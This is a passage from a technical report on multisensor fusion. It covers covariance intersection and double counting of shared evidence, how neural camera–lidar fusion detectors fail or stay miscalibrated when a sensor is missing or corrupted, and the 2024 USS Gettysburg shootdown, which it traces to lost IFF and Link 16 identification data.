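Here P_A and P_B are the covariance matrices of the two inputs, which give the variance on each axis and how the errors on different axes vary together. P is the covariance matrix of the fused estimate x, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Without ω and 1 − ω, the formula would be the ordinary one for independent estimates.

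The original argument is geometric and represents each input's uncertainty as an ellipse on a map, with both ellipses drawn around the same centre for comparison. The best way to combine the inputs depends on their correlation, but the resulting ellipse always lies within the overlap of the two input ellipses. In their chapter of the *Handbook of multisensor data fusion* (Hall and Llinas, 2001), Julier and Uhlmann choose an ellipse that encloses the whole overlap and passes through the points where the input ellipses cross. Changing ω produces different ellipses of this kind, and a computer picks the smallest. According to Forsling and colleagues, the basic idea had appeared earlier under the name "Gaussian intersection".

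The overlap explains the name, but *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) warns against treating the overlap itself as the fused error. The guarantee is easier to see in another form of the same formula, which divides A's variance by ω and B's by 1 − ω and then fuses them as if they were independent. Suppose the fused estimate gives A a weight of k and B a weight of l, and their standard deviations are σ_A and σ_B. Correlation can add at most 2klσ_Aσ_B to the variance. The inflation adds:

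k²σ_A²(1 − ω)/ω + l²σ_B² ω/(1 − ω)

Subtracting 2klσ_Aσ_B from this sum leaves a perfect square, which is never negative. The extra variance is therefore always at least as large as the most that correlation could contribute. Forsling and colleagues give the equivalent proof for matrices.

As an example, take one sensor that is precise from east to west and another that is precise from north to south. The first has variances of 100 and 400 m² on the two axes, and the second has 400 and 100. Equal weighting, which is the best choice here because the inputs mirror each other, gives the following on each axis:

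1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/400) = 160

Assuming that the errors are independent would give a variance of 80 on each axis. Both methods put the aircraft in the same place and differ only in the variance they give. The actual variance on each axis is 80 if the errors are independent, 112 if errors on the same axis have a correlation of 0.5, and 144 if they are perfectly correlated. A stated variance of 160 covers all of these cases and less favourable ones where one sensor's east–west error is correlated with the other's north–south error.

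Julier and Uhlmann tested covariance intersection in a simulation with four trackers in a ring, all following one object moving along a line. One tracker measured position, two measured velocity and one measured acceleration. When the trackers treated each other's estimates as independent, nearly every stated error was too small. With covariance intersection, no stated error was too small, and each tracker still benefited from the network. For the tracker that measured position, the stated variance of position fell from 0.88 to 0.61. The other three, which could not determine position at all when disconnected, reached variances between 1.2 and 1.5.

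Every tracker in this simulation used the same model of motion that generated the data, which made the test easier. The simulation shows that the method handles circulating information, but not how it would perform with a poor model of an aircraft's behaviour.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Covariance intersection helps most when the inputs are precise on different axes. If they are equally precise on every axis, the stated error is no smaller than that of a single input, even with ten independent radars. For the pair with variances of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the method gives a variance of 100, although the average has a true variance of 75. If one input is better on every axis, the method discards the other, so it would use radar A alone even if B were fully independent.

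Setting the weight ω to 0.5 by default never understates the error, but it can waste good data. Julier and Uhlmann point out that fusing a precise estimate with a very poor one at this setting can nearly double the variance. The computer therefore needs to search for the best ω at each update, which takes time.

A similar precaution is possible for identities. Raising each likelihood ratio to a power, with powers that add up to one, stops identical reports from accumulating. With equal powers, three reports with ratios of 5 combine to a ratio of 5, which gives a probability of 20%. That is correct for three copies of the same report, but if the reports are independent, the probability should be 86% and the rule discards most of the evidence. A commander who always used this rule would sometimes fail to recognize a real attack, so guarding against double counting is not automatically safer.

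Could a cleverer formula avoid the cost? Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, prove that it could not under the following assumptions:

- There are two inputs, and the errors of each average out to zero.
- The stated error of each input is at least as large as its actual error.
- The fused estimate is a weighted sum of the inputs.
- The correlation is unknown, and the stated error must be large enough for every possible value.
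- The size of the stated error is measured by a quantity such as the sum of its variances or the determinant of its covariance matrix, which must grow whenever the error does.

Under these conditions, covariance intersection with the best ω gives the smallest possible stated error. Reinhardt and colleagues proved this in 2015 for two estimates of the same complete set of quantities. The newer result also covers partial estimates, such as when one source supplies only an east–west position and the other only a north–south position.

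The proof by Trumpf and colleagues builds on the geometric argument. For each possible correlation, they find the best fused estimate and its error ellipse. Together, these ellipses fill the interior of the overlap between the input ellipses, so a rule that is safe for every correlation must give an error ellipse that covers the overlap. They then use a theorem by William Kahan to show that any ellipse covering the overlap also contains one from the covariance intersection family. So no safe rule can do better than the best member of that family.

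The result covers only the worst case and a stated bound, so it does not show that the method produces the most accurate position in an ordinary case. A smaller bound may be possible if engineers know something about the structure of the correlation, such as which part of an error is independent. Any less cautious method must use such knowledge or give up part of the guarantee.

Researchers have proposed several less cautious methods. *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, by Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, discusses one because covariance intersection can be too conservative. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) describes another, which produces an ellipse inside the overlap. This is attractive when covariance intersection gives a very loose bound, as in one of that paper's examples. But by the reasoning of Trumpf and colleagues, an ellipse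 smaller than the overlap cannot be safe in every direction for every correlation.

### Sending measurements or keeping track of what is shared

Units can avoid much of the problem by sending measurements instead of tracks, as the U.S. Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) does. If A and B exchange their original measurements, each unit has both and correctly computes a variance of 50. If A's measurement is labelled with the radar and the time, the receiver can recognize and discard any further copies. Each unit also runs one filter over all the measurements, so it never has to merge separate tracks that share an assumption about the aircraft's motion.

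This increases the communications and processing load, and it does not remove errors that the measurements share, such as those caused by a fault in a common navigation reference. It may also fail to prevent double counting outside the network. Two CEC ships compute their tracks from largely the same measurements, so a receiver on the older Link 16 that fused both ships' tracks as independent would count most of that evidence twice.

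When units can only send tracks, they may be able to subtract what they already share. Information, in this calculation, is one divided by the variance:

combined information = information at A + information at B − shared information

After the first message in the earlier exchange, A has information of 1/100 and B has 2/100, of which 1/100 came from A. Adding the two and subtracting the shared 1/100 leaves 2/100, which gives the correct variance of 50.

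The subtraction is simple if there is only one route between A and B, since each can remember what it last sent and received. In a ring, A's information may also return through a third unit. Julier and Uhlmann note that optimal fusion in such a ring requires full knowledge of the network's layout and of the state of every node. Forsling and colleagues show that moving targets also complicate the subtraction. Each prediction mixes the shared information with uncertainty about the target's motion, so after several steps a unit can no longer subtract the old information cleanly.

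A fuller solution is to attach to every estimate a record of the measurements it contains, so that a receiver can identify them whatever route the estimate took. In *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck propose an algorithm that tracks dependencies without a central fusion unit. Such records can become large. In the related problem of robot mapping, Julier and Uhlmann note that keeping every correlation among n landmarks takes storage and computation proportional to n², which at the time limited real-time maps to a few hundred landmarks. By combining covariance intersection with another mapping method, they could update a map of 15,000 landmarks.

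Sending everything to one centre would make it easier to track which evidence has already been counted, but the whole network would depend on that centre. Forsling and colleagues note that decentralized networks can survive the loss of a unit and that units can join or leave during operation. For armed forces that expect to lose ships, aircraft and radio links, these advantages may justify a less precise estimate.

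A compromise called split covariance intersection separates error that may be correlated from error known to be independent, and inflates only the first. In the example with two variances of 100, suppose half of each is known to be independent noise. With equal weights, the method inflates the other half from 50 to 100, which raises each variance to 150, and fusing them gives 75, the true value. Assuming independence gives 50, and ordinary covariance intersection gives 100. In the four-tracker simulation, a version of this method reduced the position variance of one velocity tracker from 1.22 to 0.36.

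For identities, even a brief record of the source can help a great deal. A note that three "hostile" reports all come from one IFF reading at 0650 is enough to show that the probability that the contact is hostile is 20% rather than 86%. But the record has to stay with the report, and staff officers and language models often leave it out of their summaries.

### Biased inputs and wrong associations

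Covariance intersection protects against unknown correlation but not against inputs whose stated errors are too small. Julier and Uhlmann describe the method as "consistent estimates in, consistent estimates out" and say that potentially faulty sensors need separate fault detection. In the two-axis example, suppose the second sensor has an unreported bias of 60 m on the north-south axis, where its stated error is small. Its weight on that axis is 0.8, so the fused position is off by 48 m on average, but the reported standard deviation is still 12.6 m.

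As with the biased radar earlier, a larger stated error would solve the problem, this time because the method would discard the sensor, but somebody has to know about the bias first. The formula cannot detect the bias because, as Trumpf and colleagues point out, the optimal rule depends only on the stated errors of the two estimates, not their values.

A wrong association goes unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose the two sensors are following different aircraft, 400 m apart east to west, and the system treats them as one. Covariance intersection places a single aircraft between them, 80 m from one and 320 m from the other, and again gives a standard deviation of 12.6 m. A separate check of the distance between the reports could reveal the mistake, because 400 m is far more than the stated errors explain.

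These checks work less well when the inputs share errors. If the two estimates with variances of 100 are independent, the difference between them should have a variance of 200. With a correlation of 0.5, that variance is only 100, because the shared error cancels out of the difference. An operator could easily mistake the unusually close agreement for accuracy.

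## Neural networks that combine cameras, lidar and radar when one sensor fails

The inverse-variance rule and covariance intersection both start from each sensor's stated error. A neural network that fuses sensors usually receives no stated errors and instead learns from examples how much to rely on each sensor. It converts each sensor's data into lists of numbers called features, combines them and predicts which objects are present and where. During training, a program compares the network's predictions for many thousands of scenes with labels that people have added, and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

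Training produces weights that work well on average across the training data. No single weight represents how much the network relies on its camera or its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. An engineer who learns that a radar is biased can raise its stated error, but a trained network generally has no such setting. If every training scene came from working sensors, the network has had no chance to learn what data from a faulty one looks like.

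### Why a network can neglect a working sensor

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, use a simple linear model to explain how a network with two good sensors can come to depend on one. Each source measures something of its own, and both measure a third quantity. With invented numbers, suppose the correct answer is z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃, where only source 1 measures z₁, only source 2 measures z₂, and both measure z₃. The model has to divide the weight of 10 between the two measurements of z₃:

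prediction = z₁ + z₂ + g₁ × (z₃ from source 1) + g₂ × (z₃ from source 2)

When both sources work, any division in which g₁ and g₂ add up to 10 gives a perfect answer, so good and bad divisions perform equally well on clean training data. They differ only when a source fails, for example when each of its measurements has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Weights on the shared quantity (g₁ and g₂) | Typical error if source 1 is noisy | Typical error if source 2 is noisy |
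|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 and 9 | 1.4 | 9.1 |

Both versions look redundant on paper, since either source can supply the shared quantity. The second version barely uses that redundancy.

The weight can be divided unevenly, but Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution to this problem divides it equally. Deep networks do not guarantee an equal division, and those that combine cameras with lidar tend to depend on the lidar. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that camera malfunctions do less damage than lidar malfunctions for this reason. Some of this dependence is sensible, because lidar measures distance directly and a camera does not. It becomes a problem if the network cannot fall back on the camera when the lidar fails.

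### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion networks come in three types, early, intermediate and late, which correspond roughly to the data, feature and decision levels described earlier. Early fusion requires inputs in compatible formats because they all pass through one shared network, while late fusion gives each sensor its own network. Moayedikia (2026) writes in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* that intermediate fusion has become the dominant approach.

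With late fusion, the failure of one sensor leaves the other's conclusion intact. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), which describes a drone that searches for camouflaged vehicles with three kinds of camera, cites this as an advantage. Combining finished detections also requires less exact alignment between the images. But late fusion cannot recover a target that was too faint for any one sensor to detect, and *Small Target Detection Based on Mask-Enhanced Attention Fusion of Visible and Infrared* (2026) warns that the method tends to double-count.

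In intermediate fusion, the later layers are trained on features from both sensors together. If one sensor's features disappear or change, the combination may be unlike anything in the training data. *UniBEV* (2023) found that a weighted average of the sensors' features withstood the loss of a sensor better than concatenation, which places the features side by side. This may be because an average over the one remaining sensor still resembles a normal input, whereas concatenation leaves part of the input blank.

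### Removing one sensor entirely

In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They simulated failures by deleting sensor data. Their main measure was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects in the right places and reports fewer false ones. The table shows seven of the detectors.

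| Detector | All sensors working | No lidar | Lidar covers only 120° | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.2 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 56.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 53.9 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 59.7 |
| CMT (trained with sensors dropped) | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
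| MoME (trained with sensors dropped) | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

When all the sensors worked, every fused detector beat both single-sensor detectors. Without lidar, TransFusion, DeepInteraction, SparseFusion and three other fused detectors scored between 0.0 and 0.2, even though all six cameras were still working. The camera-only detector DETR3D scored 34.9, which shows that the images still contained a good deal of information that the fused detectors failed to use. The gap between the scores is not an exact measure of what the fused detectors lost, because DETR3D is older and has a different design.

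The order of processing may explain some of these zeros. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes how TransFusion uses lidar to guide its search for evidence in the images. Without lidar, such a network may have no candidate objects to look for, even if the images are clear.

When the lidar partly failed and covered only a third of the full circle, the same six detectors scored between 20 and 24. They did worse than the camera-only detector, even though they had every camera and some lidar. When the cameras failed instead, the six scored between 54 and 62, close to the lidar-only detector's 56.

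Fusion held up much better when bad weather degraded mainly the less important sensor. In simulated snow, the best camera-only detector in Park and colleagues' comparison scored 5.7 and the best lidar-only detector 55.9, while five of six fused detectors scored between 62 and 64. TransFusion allows a fairer comparison because it has both fused and lidar-only versions. On real night-time scenes, the fused version scored 39.8 and the lidar-only version 37.5. In rain, they scored 67.5 and 64.0.

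### A corrupted sensor that keeps reporting

A missing sensor is relatively easy to notice because its data stop. Thai and colleagues studied sensors that remain connected, synchronized and aligned but deliver bad data, which is close to what this report calls a silent fault. One of their tests simulated lidar crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up stray pulses from another lidar.

They used MoME, a detector that Park and colleagues had designed to survive sensor failures. Its score fell from 71.2 to 42.4 when they removed the lidar, and to 10.8 when the lidar data was corrupted by crosstalk. Comparing these two results is more informative than the comparison with DETR3D, because only the lidar data differs.

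MoME has three decoders, which turn features into detections. One reads camera features, one reads lidar features and one reads both. A router, trained on examples in which one sensor was either fully present or fully absent, assigns each candidate object to a decoder. Park and colleagues report that it sends 92% of candidates to the camera decoder when the lidar is gone, but sends 99% to the joint decoder in simulated fog and 95% in simulated snow, about the same as in clear conditions. Under crosstalk the lidar still delivers plenty of points, so the router probably kept using them.

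Crosstalk affects some fused detectors less severely. Two detectors that Thai and colleagues tested on KITTI, another driving dataset, lost about one point or less. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that a version of its detector lost an average of only 6.7 points of mAP across many simulated corruptions, falling to 63.1. But MoME's result shows that a network can pass a test with a sensor removed and still fail badly when that sensor delivers bad data.

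In tests on KITTI with simulated weather, the average precision for cars of Focals Conv-F, which also combines cameras and lidar, fell from 85.9 in clear conditions to 45.1 in fog, 42.0 in rain and 34.6 in snow. These scores cover only one class, so they are not comparable with the nuScenes figures. RoboFusion, a detector with about twice as many parameters, scored 85.3 in the same snow test. It processed about three frames a second, compared with 23 for Focals Conv-F, although the two speeds were measured differently. Since all these detectors fuse sensors, it is unclear from these results whether lidar or a camera alone would have done better.

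### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Detectors attach a confidence score to each object, and ideally these scores would drop when a sensor fails. Mean average precision (mAP) cannot show whether they do, because it uses the scores only to rank detections. Halving every score would leave it unchanged. A detector could therefore have a high mAP and still be badly overconfident.

Moayedikia reviewed research on missing sensors and found that it focuses almost entirely on accuracy. None of the methods he covers came with a measurement of calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For most of the failures described above, we therefore don't know whether the detectors' confidence was still justified.

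Even when a detector's confidence falls, the operator may not be warned. Thai and colleagues show example scenes that display only the objects Focals Conv-F detected with a confidence of at least 0.5. The scenes show 1 of 15 cars in snow, 5 of 19 in rain and 4 of 10 in fog. The network had either missed the other cars or scored them below the threshold. In both cases the operator would see fewer cars than were there, with no sign that the detector was uncertain.

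Confidence scores from different parts of a system may not be comparable. Park and colleagues ran MoME's three decoders side by side and kept the output with the highest confidence. With every sensor working, this scored 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder that read both sensors. They attribute the drop to uncalibrated confidence scores, since 0.8 from one decoder did not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The arrangement still reached 113% on a common robustness measure, which divides the average score under sensor failures by the score with every sensor working. The ratio was high mainly because the score with working sensors was so low.

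*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) provides the most direct evidence on confidence. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of input and measured how often confidence rose when they removed one of those inputs. For a classifier called CPM-Nets, this happened in 3% of comparisons on a dataset of bird species and 44% on a dataset of animals. For a second classifier, MIWAE, it happened in 13% to 39% of comparisons across five datasets. The datasets included faces, handwriting and malware but no driving or military scenes.

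A classifier can be right to become more confident when it loses an input, although Ma and colleagues argue that a trustworthy one never should. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be hostile or not, one sensor's report has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of "hostile", and another's has a ratio of 9 against. Together, the reports leave the probability at 50%. Without the second sensor, Bayes' rule correctly gives 90%. Some increases are therefore legitimate, so the 44% is not a rate of overconfidence. It is still a reason for concern, because a classifier that often becomes more confident with less information may be relying too heavily on one input.

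In their breakdown, the classifier relied too heavily on the first input for some samples within one dataset and on the second for others, so giving one input less weight throughout would help some cases and harm others.

### Training remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to drop sensors at random during training, so that the network learns to work without any one of them. When Park and colleagues trained MoME's router, they removed the camera in a third of cases, the lidar in a third and neither in the rest. CMT, which also trained with missing sensors, still scored 38.3 points without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar after training with a dropping probability of 15%. This training does not appear to make CMT or MoME less accurate when all sensors work, as both score about as well as the best detectors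 that collapsed when a sensor failed. But they differ from those detectors in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping sensors.

Kim and Ghosh tested a related remedy, training with noise, on AVOD, a detector that fuses camera and lidar. In their tests on KITTI, they added strong random noise to one sensor at a time. For moderately difficult cars, AVOD's average precision fell from 72.7 to about 64 with noise on one sensor and to 41.8 with noise on the other. Training with noise on a single sensor at a time raised the worse result to 62.1 but lowered the score with sound sensors to 67.1. For easy and hard cars, the score with sound sensors fell by less than half a point. Kim and Ghosh compared fused detectors with one another, so their main results do not show whether a single sound sensor would have beaten the fused detector.

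Adding noise to both sensors at once during training raised the worse result only to 52.7. The linear model shows why. Suppose z₂, which only source 2 measures, has a weight of 5 instead of 1. Training with noise on both sources at once still gives the two sources equal weights of 5 on the shared quantity, which leaves a typical error of 7.1 when source 2 is noisy. Training with noise on one source at a time shifts those weights to 6.2 for source 1 and 3.8 for source 2. The typical error is then 6.3 whichever source fails.

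Thai and colleagues add small repair modules to a trained detector. The modules learn to correct damaged features before the detector combines them. The rest of the detector needs no retraining, which may matter to an armed force that has already tested and approved its detector.

| Remedy and test | Score under the fault, before and after | Score with sound sensors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
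| Kim and Ghosh: training with noise on one sensor at a time, KITTI | 41.8 → 62.1 | 72.7 → 67.1 |
| Thai and colleagues: repair modules, simulated snow, KITTI | 34.6 → 54.7 | 85.9 → 86.0 |
| Thai and colleagues: repair modules, lidar crosstalk, nuScenes | 10.8 → 16.3 | 71.2 → 70.7 |

The repair modules recovered much of the performance lost in snow but little of that lost under crosstalk. Even with them, MoME would have done far better under crosstalk with its lidar switched off. The modules did not help when the lidar was missing entirely, because they can only improve features that still contain useful information.

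Other methods estimate the quality of each input and adjust its influence. MoME's router does this for each candidate object and adds only 4 milliseconds to a processing time of 270. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that does it for each part of an image. The detector combines optical images with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images through cloud and darkness. The paper lists military reconnaissance among the detector's uses. The network learns reference patterns for reliable features, then gives less weight to parts of the image where the features differ from these patterns in size or direction.

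The measure of size might miss a fault that affects the whole image evenly. It divides each departure by the largest one in the image, so doubling every departure would leave all the scores the same. The comparison of directions could still detect such a fault.

If one image is missing, Zhao and colleagues' system first reconstructs it from the other. The reconstruction can give the network an input in the format it expects, but contains no new measurement. If the network treats a radar image inferred from an optical one as separate evidence, it counts the optical image twice. Zhao and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that earlier systems gave unreliable reconstructed regions as much weight as real ones. Reconstruction also tends to fail when the missing sensor matters most. *Missing No More* (2026), which infers infrared information from visible images, acknowledges that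 its method cannot fully replace an infrared camera in heavy fog, because the visible camera often misses important targets.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to penalize the classifier during training whenever it is more confident with an input removed than with all inputs present. For CPM-Nets on the animal dataset, this reduced the share of such cases from 44% to 29%. Accuracy with uncorrupted inputs rose by between 0.5 and 2.4 points in the comparisons they report, though several of these gains were small relative to the variation between runs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) uses a similar penalty. Training can reduce such a penalty either by lowering the network's confidence when inputs are missing or by raising it when all are present, and the second would make overconfidence worse. Ma and colleagues found that confidence with all inputs present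 stayed about the same for most samples.

Moayedikia instead calibrates the system separately for each combination of working sensors. His method builds on conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible labels rather than a single one. For each example with a known label, engineers score how poorly that label fits the network's output. They then set a threshold above, for example, 90% of these scores. For a new object, the system lists every label whose score is below the threshold, and about 90% of these lists contain the correct label.

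This guarantee fails if engineers set the threshold with both sensors working and one then fails, because correct labels tend to fit the output less well. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of sensors restores it. With a camera and radar, the list for a vehicle might be just "hostile", and with radar alone it might grow to "hostile or neutral", which would show the operator that the missing camera matters. Moayedikia reports that the method reached its target for every combination of inputs on one synthetic problem and three real datasets, with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, the lists are longer when inputs are missing, and the method needs enough labelled examples for every combination, and four sensors have 15 combinations.

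The method chooses its threshold based on which sensors are present, so it accounts for missing sensors but not corrupted ones. If a lidar suffers from crosstalk but keeps sending data, the system counts it as available and applies the threshold meant for a working lidar.

### From road vehicles to military sensors

Most of these experiments use data from cars, partly because few public military datasets exist, but the underlying mechanism doesn't depend on the vehicle. Whatever the sensors, clean training data cannot show how much a network will rely on each one for information they share, and training the network to handle a missing sensor does not ensure that it can handle a corrupted one. These results apply to networks with learned weights and have little bearing on systems such as CEC.

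The scores carry over poorly from cars to military systems. Lidar dominates in cars because it measures nearby objects precisely, but a warship or a reconnaissance drone relies more on radar and on optical or infrared cameras, often at much longer range. Developers of a military network have to measure which sensor dominates, for instance by removing one input at a time (source ablation). *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) notes that research on missing inputs is still fairly limited for infrared and visible cameras. According to *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026), most public datasets for that pair come from cities and do not reflect conditions at sea, such as fog.

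A car's sensors are also mounted on the same vehicle and share a clock, while military sources may be on different aircraft or satellites and observe the same place at different times. Zhao and colleagues describe well-aligned pairs of optical and radar images as extremely difficult to obtain. A military network may therefore face registration and association errors as well as a failed sensor. Thai and colleagues, however, kept alignment and timing correct to study corruption alone.

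Many of the faults are also artificial. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026), for example, simulates cloud by laying blurred bright patches over optical images. This makes tests repeatable, but real cloud may affect an image differently. Averaging results over random faults also understates what an opponent could achieve. In Kim and Ghosh's first test, noise left AVOD with a score of about 64 or 42, depending on which sensor was affected. An opponent who could degrade either sensor would choose the one that left the score at 42.

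Identification is also easier in driving datasets than in military use, because the labels separate cars, pedestrians and bicycles, which differ in shape and size. Friendly and hostile forces may use the same type of vehicle or aircraft, so a sharper image may not help to tell them apart. Doing so often depends on an IFF reply or a record of who is operating where, and these experiments include neither.

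## Identification data missing from the air picture of USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the U.S. cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and fired at another. Both jets were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was defending. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The cruiser's screens did not show the jets as friendly, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. This differed from the error on the Vincennes, where the crew had attached a military code to an aircraft that never sent it.

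The Navy released its 152-page command investigation in December 2025 but redacted many of the conclusions. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and several other accounts quote it at length.

### How a warship recognizes its own aircraft

The current military version of IFF is Mode 5, which only friendly units can answer. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Gettysburg's missile system automatically queries a target before every shot and blocks the launch if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply.

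Friendly aircraft also identify themselves without being queried. Each fighter transmits its position, identity and status over the Link 16 data link in a message called Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI). The CEC network is a third source of identification data, since its shared tracks include IFF replies.

The three routes are less redundant than they look because each ends in the cruiser's own combat system. A fault there can hide a jet's identity even if the jet is transmitting normally. The launch block also depends on the IFF reply, so a missing reply removes both the friendly label and the block.

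### The night of the shootdown

The carrier group entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and the Gettysburg joined it four days later as its air and missile defence commander. On 21 December the carrier launched its first strike on Yemen's Houthi forces, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The group then reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The times below come mainly from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted investigation.

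| Time (GMT, 21 December) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1815 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16, which stays down until shortly after 2100 |
| 2109 | Ships fire at incoming missiles |
| 2151 | The strike aircraft are back on the carrier, but some fighters, tankers and an E-2D radar aircraft are still flying |
| 2323 | The Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 2324 | The ship announces an engagement by radio and fires the first missile |
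| About 40 seconds later | The ship fires at the second jet |
| 2325 | The carrier group's legal officer notices friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| About 2330 | The group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a ceasefire |

Air Force Times puts the two launches about a minute later. In either case, the crew had only a minute or two between detecting the tracks and firing.

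Radar limitations made those minutes harder. The ship's helicopter was landing, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements. The E-2D's radar was also malfunctioning. A crew that tracks an aircraft continuously can keep the identity established by an earlier reply, but if the track breaks, they may have to identify the aircraft from scratch when the radar detects it again.

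A new watch was also taking over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat. The crew believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

### What had failed and who knew

| Source of identification | Known problems | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | Old replies left on the display, Mode 5 replies missing, replies not matched with CEC tracks | Operators on earlier watches, but not the new watch or the carrier group's command |
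| Link 16 and PPLI | A three-hour outage that evening, frequent shorter losses and a fault affecting PPLI | The crew reported the outage; who knew of the PPLI fault is unclear |
| CEC | Problems since the start of the deployment, including the failure to match IFF replies | Eyer claims that the whole system was down and that the crew knew but did not report it |

Shukla cites a watch officer's log that recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF "casualties", or equipment faults, a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the IFF system failed five times. Operators reset it each time, but nobody reported the failures up the chain of command. They may have thought each reset had solved the problem, although five resets in five hours should have suggested otherwise.

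The carrier group's standing orders required every U.S. ship to have fully working IFF, so other units had reason to assume that the Gettysburg's worked. On the ship itself, the outgoing watch knew that the IFF system was unreliable. The operators who replaced them did not know about the malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

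It is less clear how much the captain, Justin Hodges, knew. Investigators concluded that he could have understood and reduced the effects of the equipment problems, but that does not establish that he knew the IFF was failing when he decided to fire.

The fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF software problem existed "across the board" and that the Navy had worked to fix it. In February 2025, months before the investigation came out, Eyer wrote that the Navy had delivered the combat software with serious faults and had not told the crew. He also wrote that IFF replies, PPLI messages and electronic warfare reports were all getting stuck in the same part of the software. He relied on unnamed informants, and the officer's statement confirms only that a widespread software fault affected IFF. If the rest of his account is right, one fault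 could have blocked several apparently independent signs that the jets were friendly.

### Evidence that the jets were friendly

The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", so it was the crew who classified an unidentified track as a missile. According to the investigation, "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly.

The way the two jets were flying was one reason to doubt that they were missiles. The first was at about 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five miles behind it at 5,000 feet. Two aircraft descending in line towards a carrier look as if they are about to land, and anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly lower and faster. But the crew had little time to notice the pattern and knew too little about the return plan to expect it.

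Other people in the group had better information. The legal officer noticed friendly symbols, which suggests that at least one display had the right identity, but the officer noticed them too late to prevent the first launch.

Eyer makes three more specific claims, which come from the same unnamed informants. One operator on the cruiser had received a Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. Another recognized the jet's radar emissions but reported them by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. These claims are consistent with a finding quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent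 the shootdown.

The accounts differ on whether the jet was transmitting over Link 16. Station HYPO repeats a report that it was not, but Shukla writes that the jet launched with working links. Both could be true if the link failed during the flight, or if the cruiser failed to process the jet's messages, which would have looked the same on the cruiser's screens.

### How a missing reply becomes evidence of an enemy

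A missile does not answer an IFF query, and a friendly aircraft appears not to answer if the ship's computer loses its reply. How strongly a missing reply suggests a missile therefore depends on how often the ship misses replies from friendly aircraft.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a missile never produces a friendly reply, and the ship fails to display 1% of replies from friendly aircraft. A missing reply then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of a missile. If the ship fails to display half of the friendly replies, the ratio is only 2. The table applies Bayes' rule for two crews. One initially gives the track a 5% chance of being a missile, and the other gives it 50% because it thinks its own aircraft have landed.

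| Friendly replies that the ship misses | Likelihood ratio of a missing reply | Probability of a missile, starting from 5% | Probability of a missile, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 34% | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | 5% | 50% |

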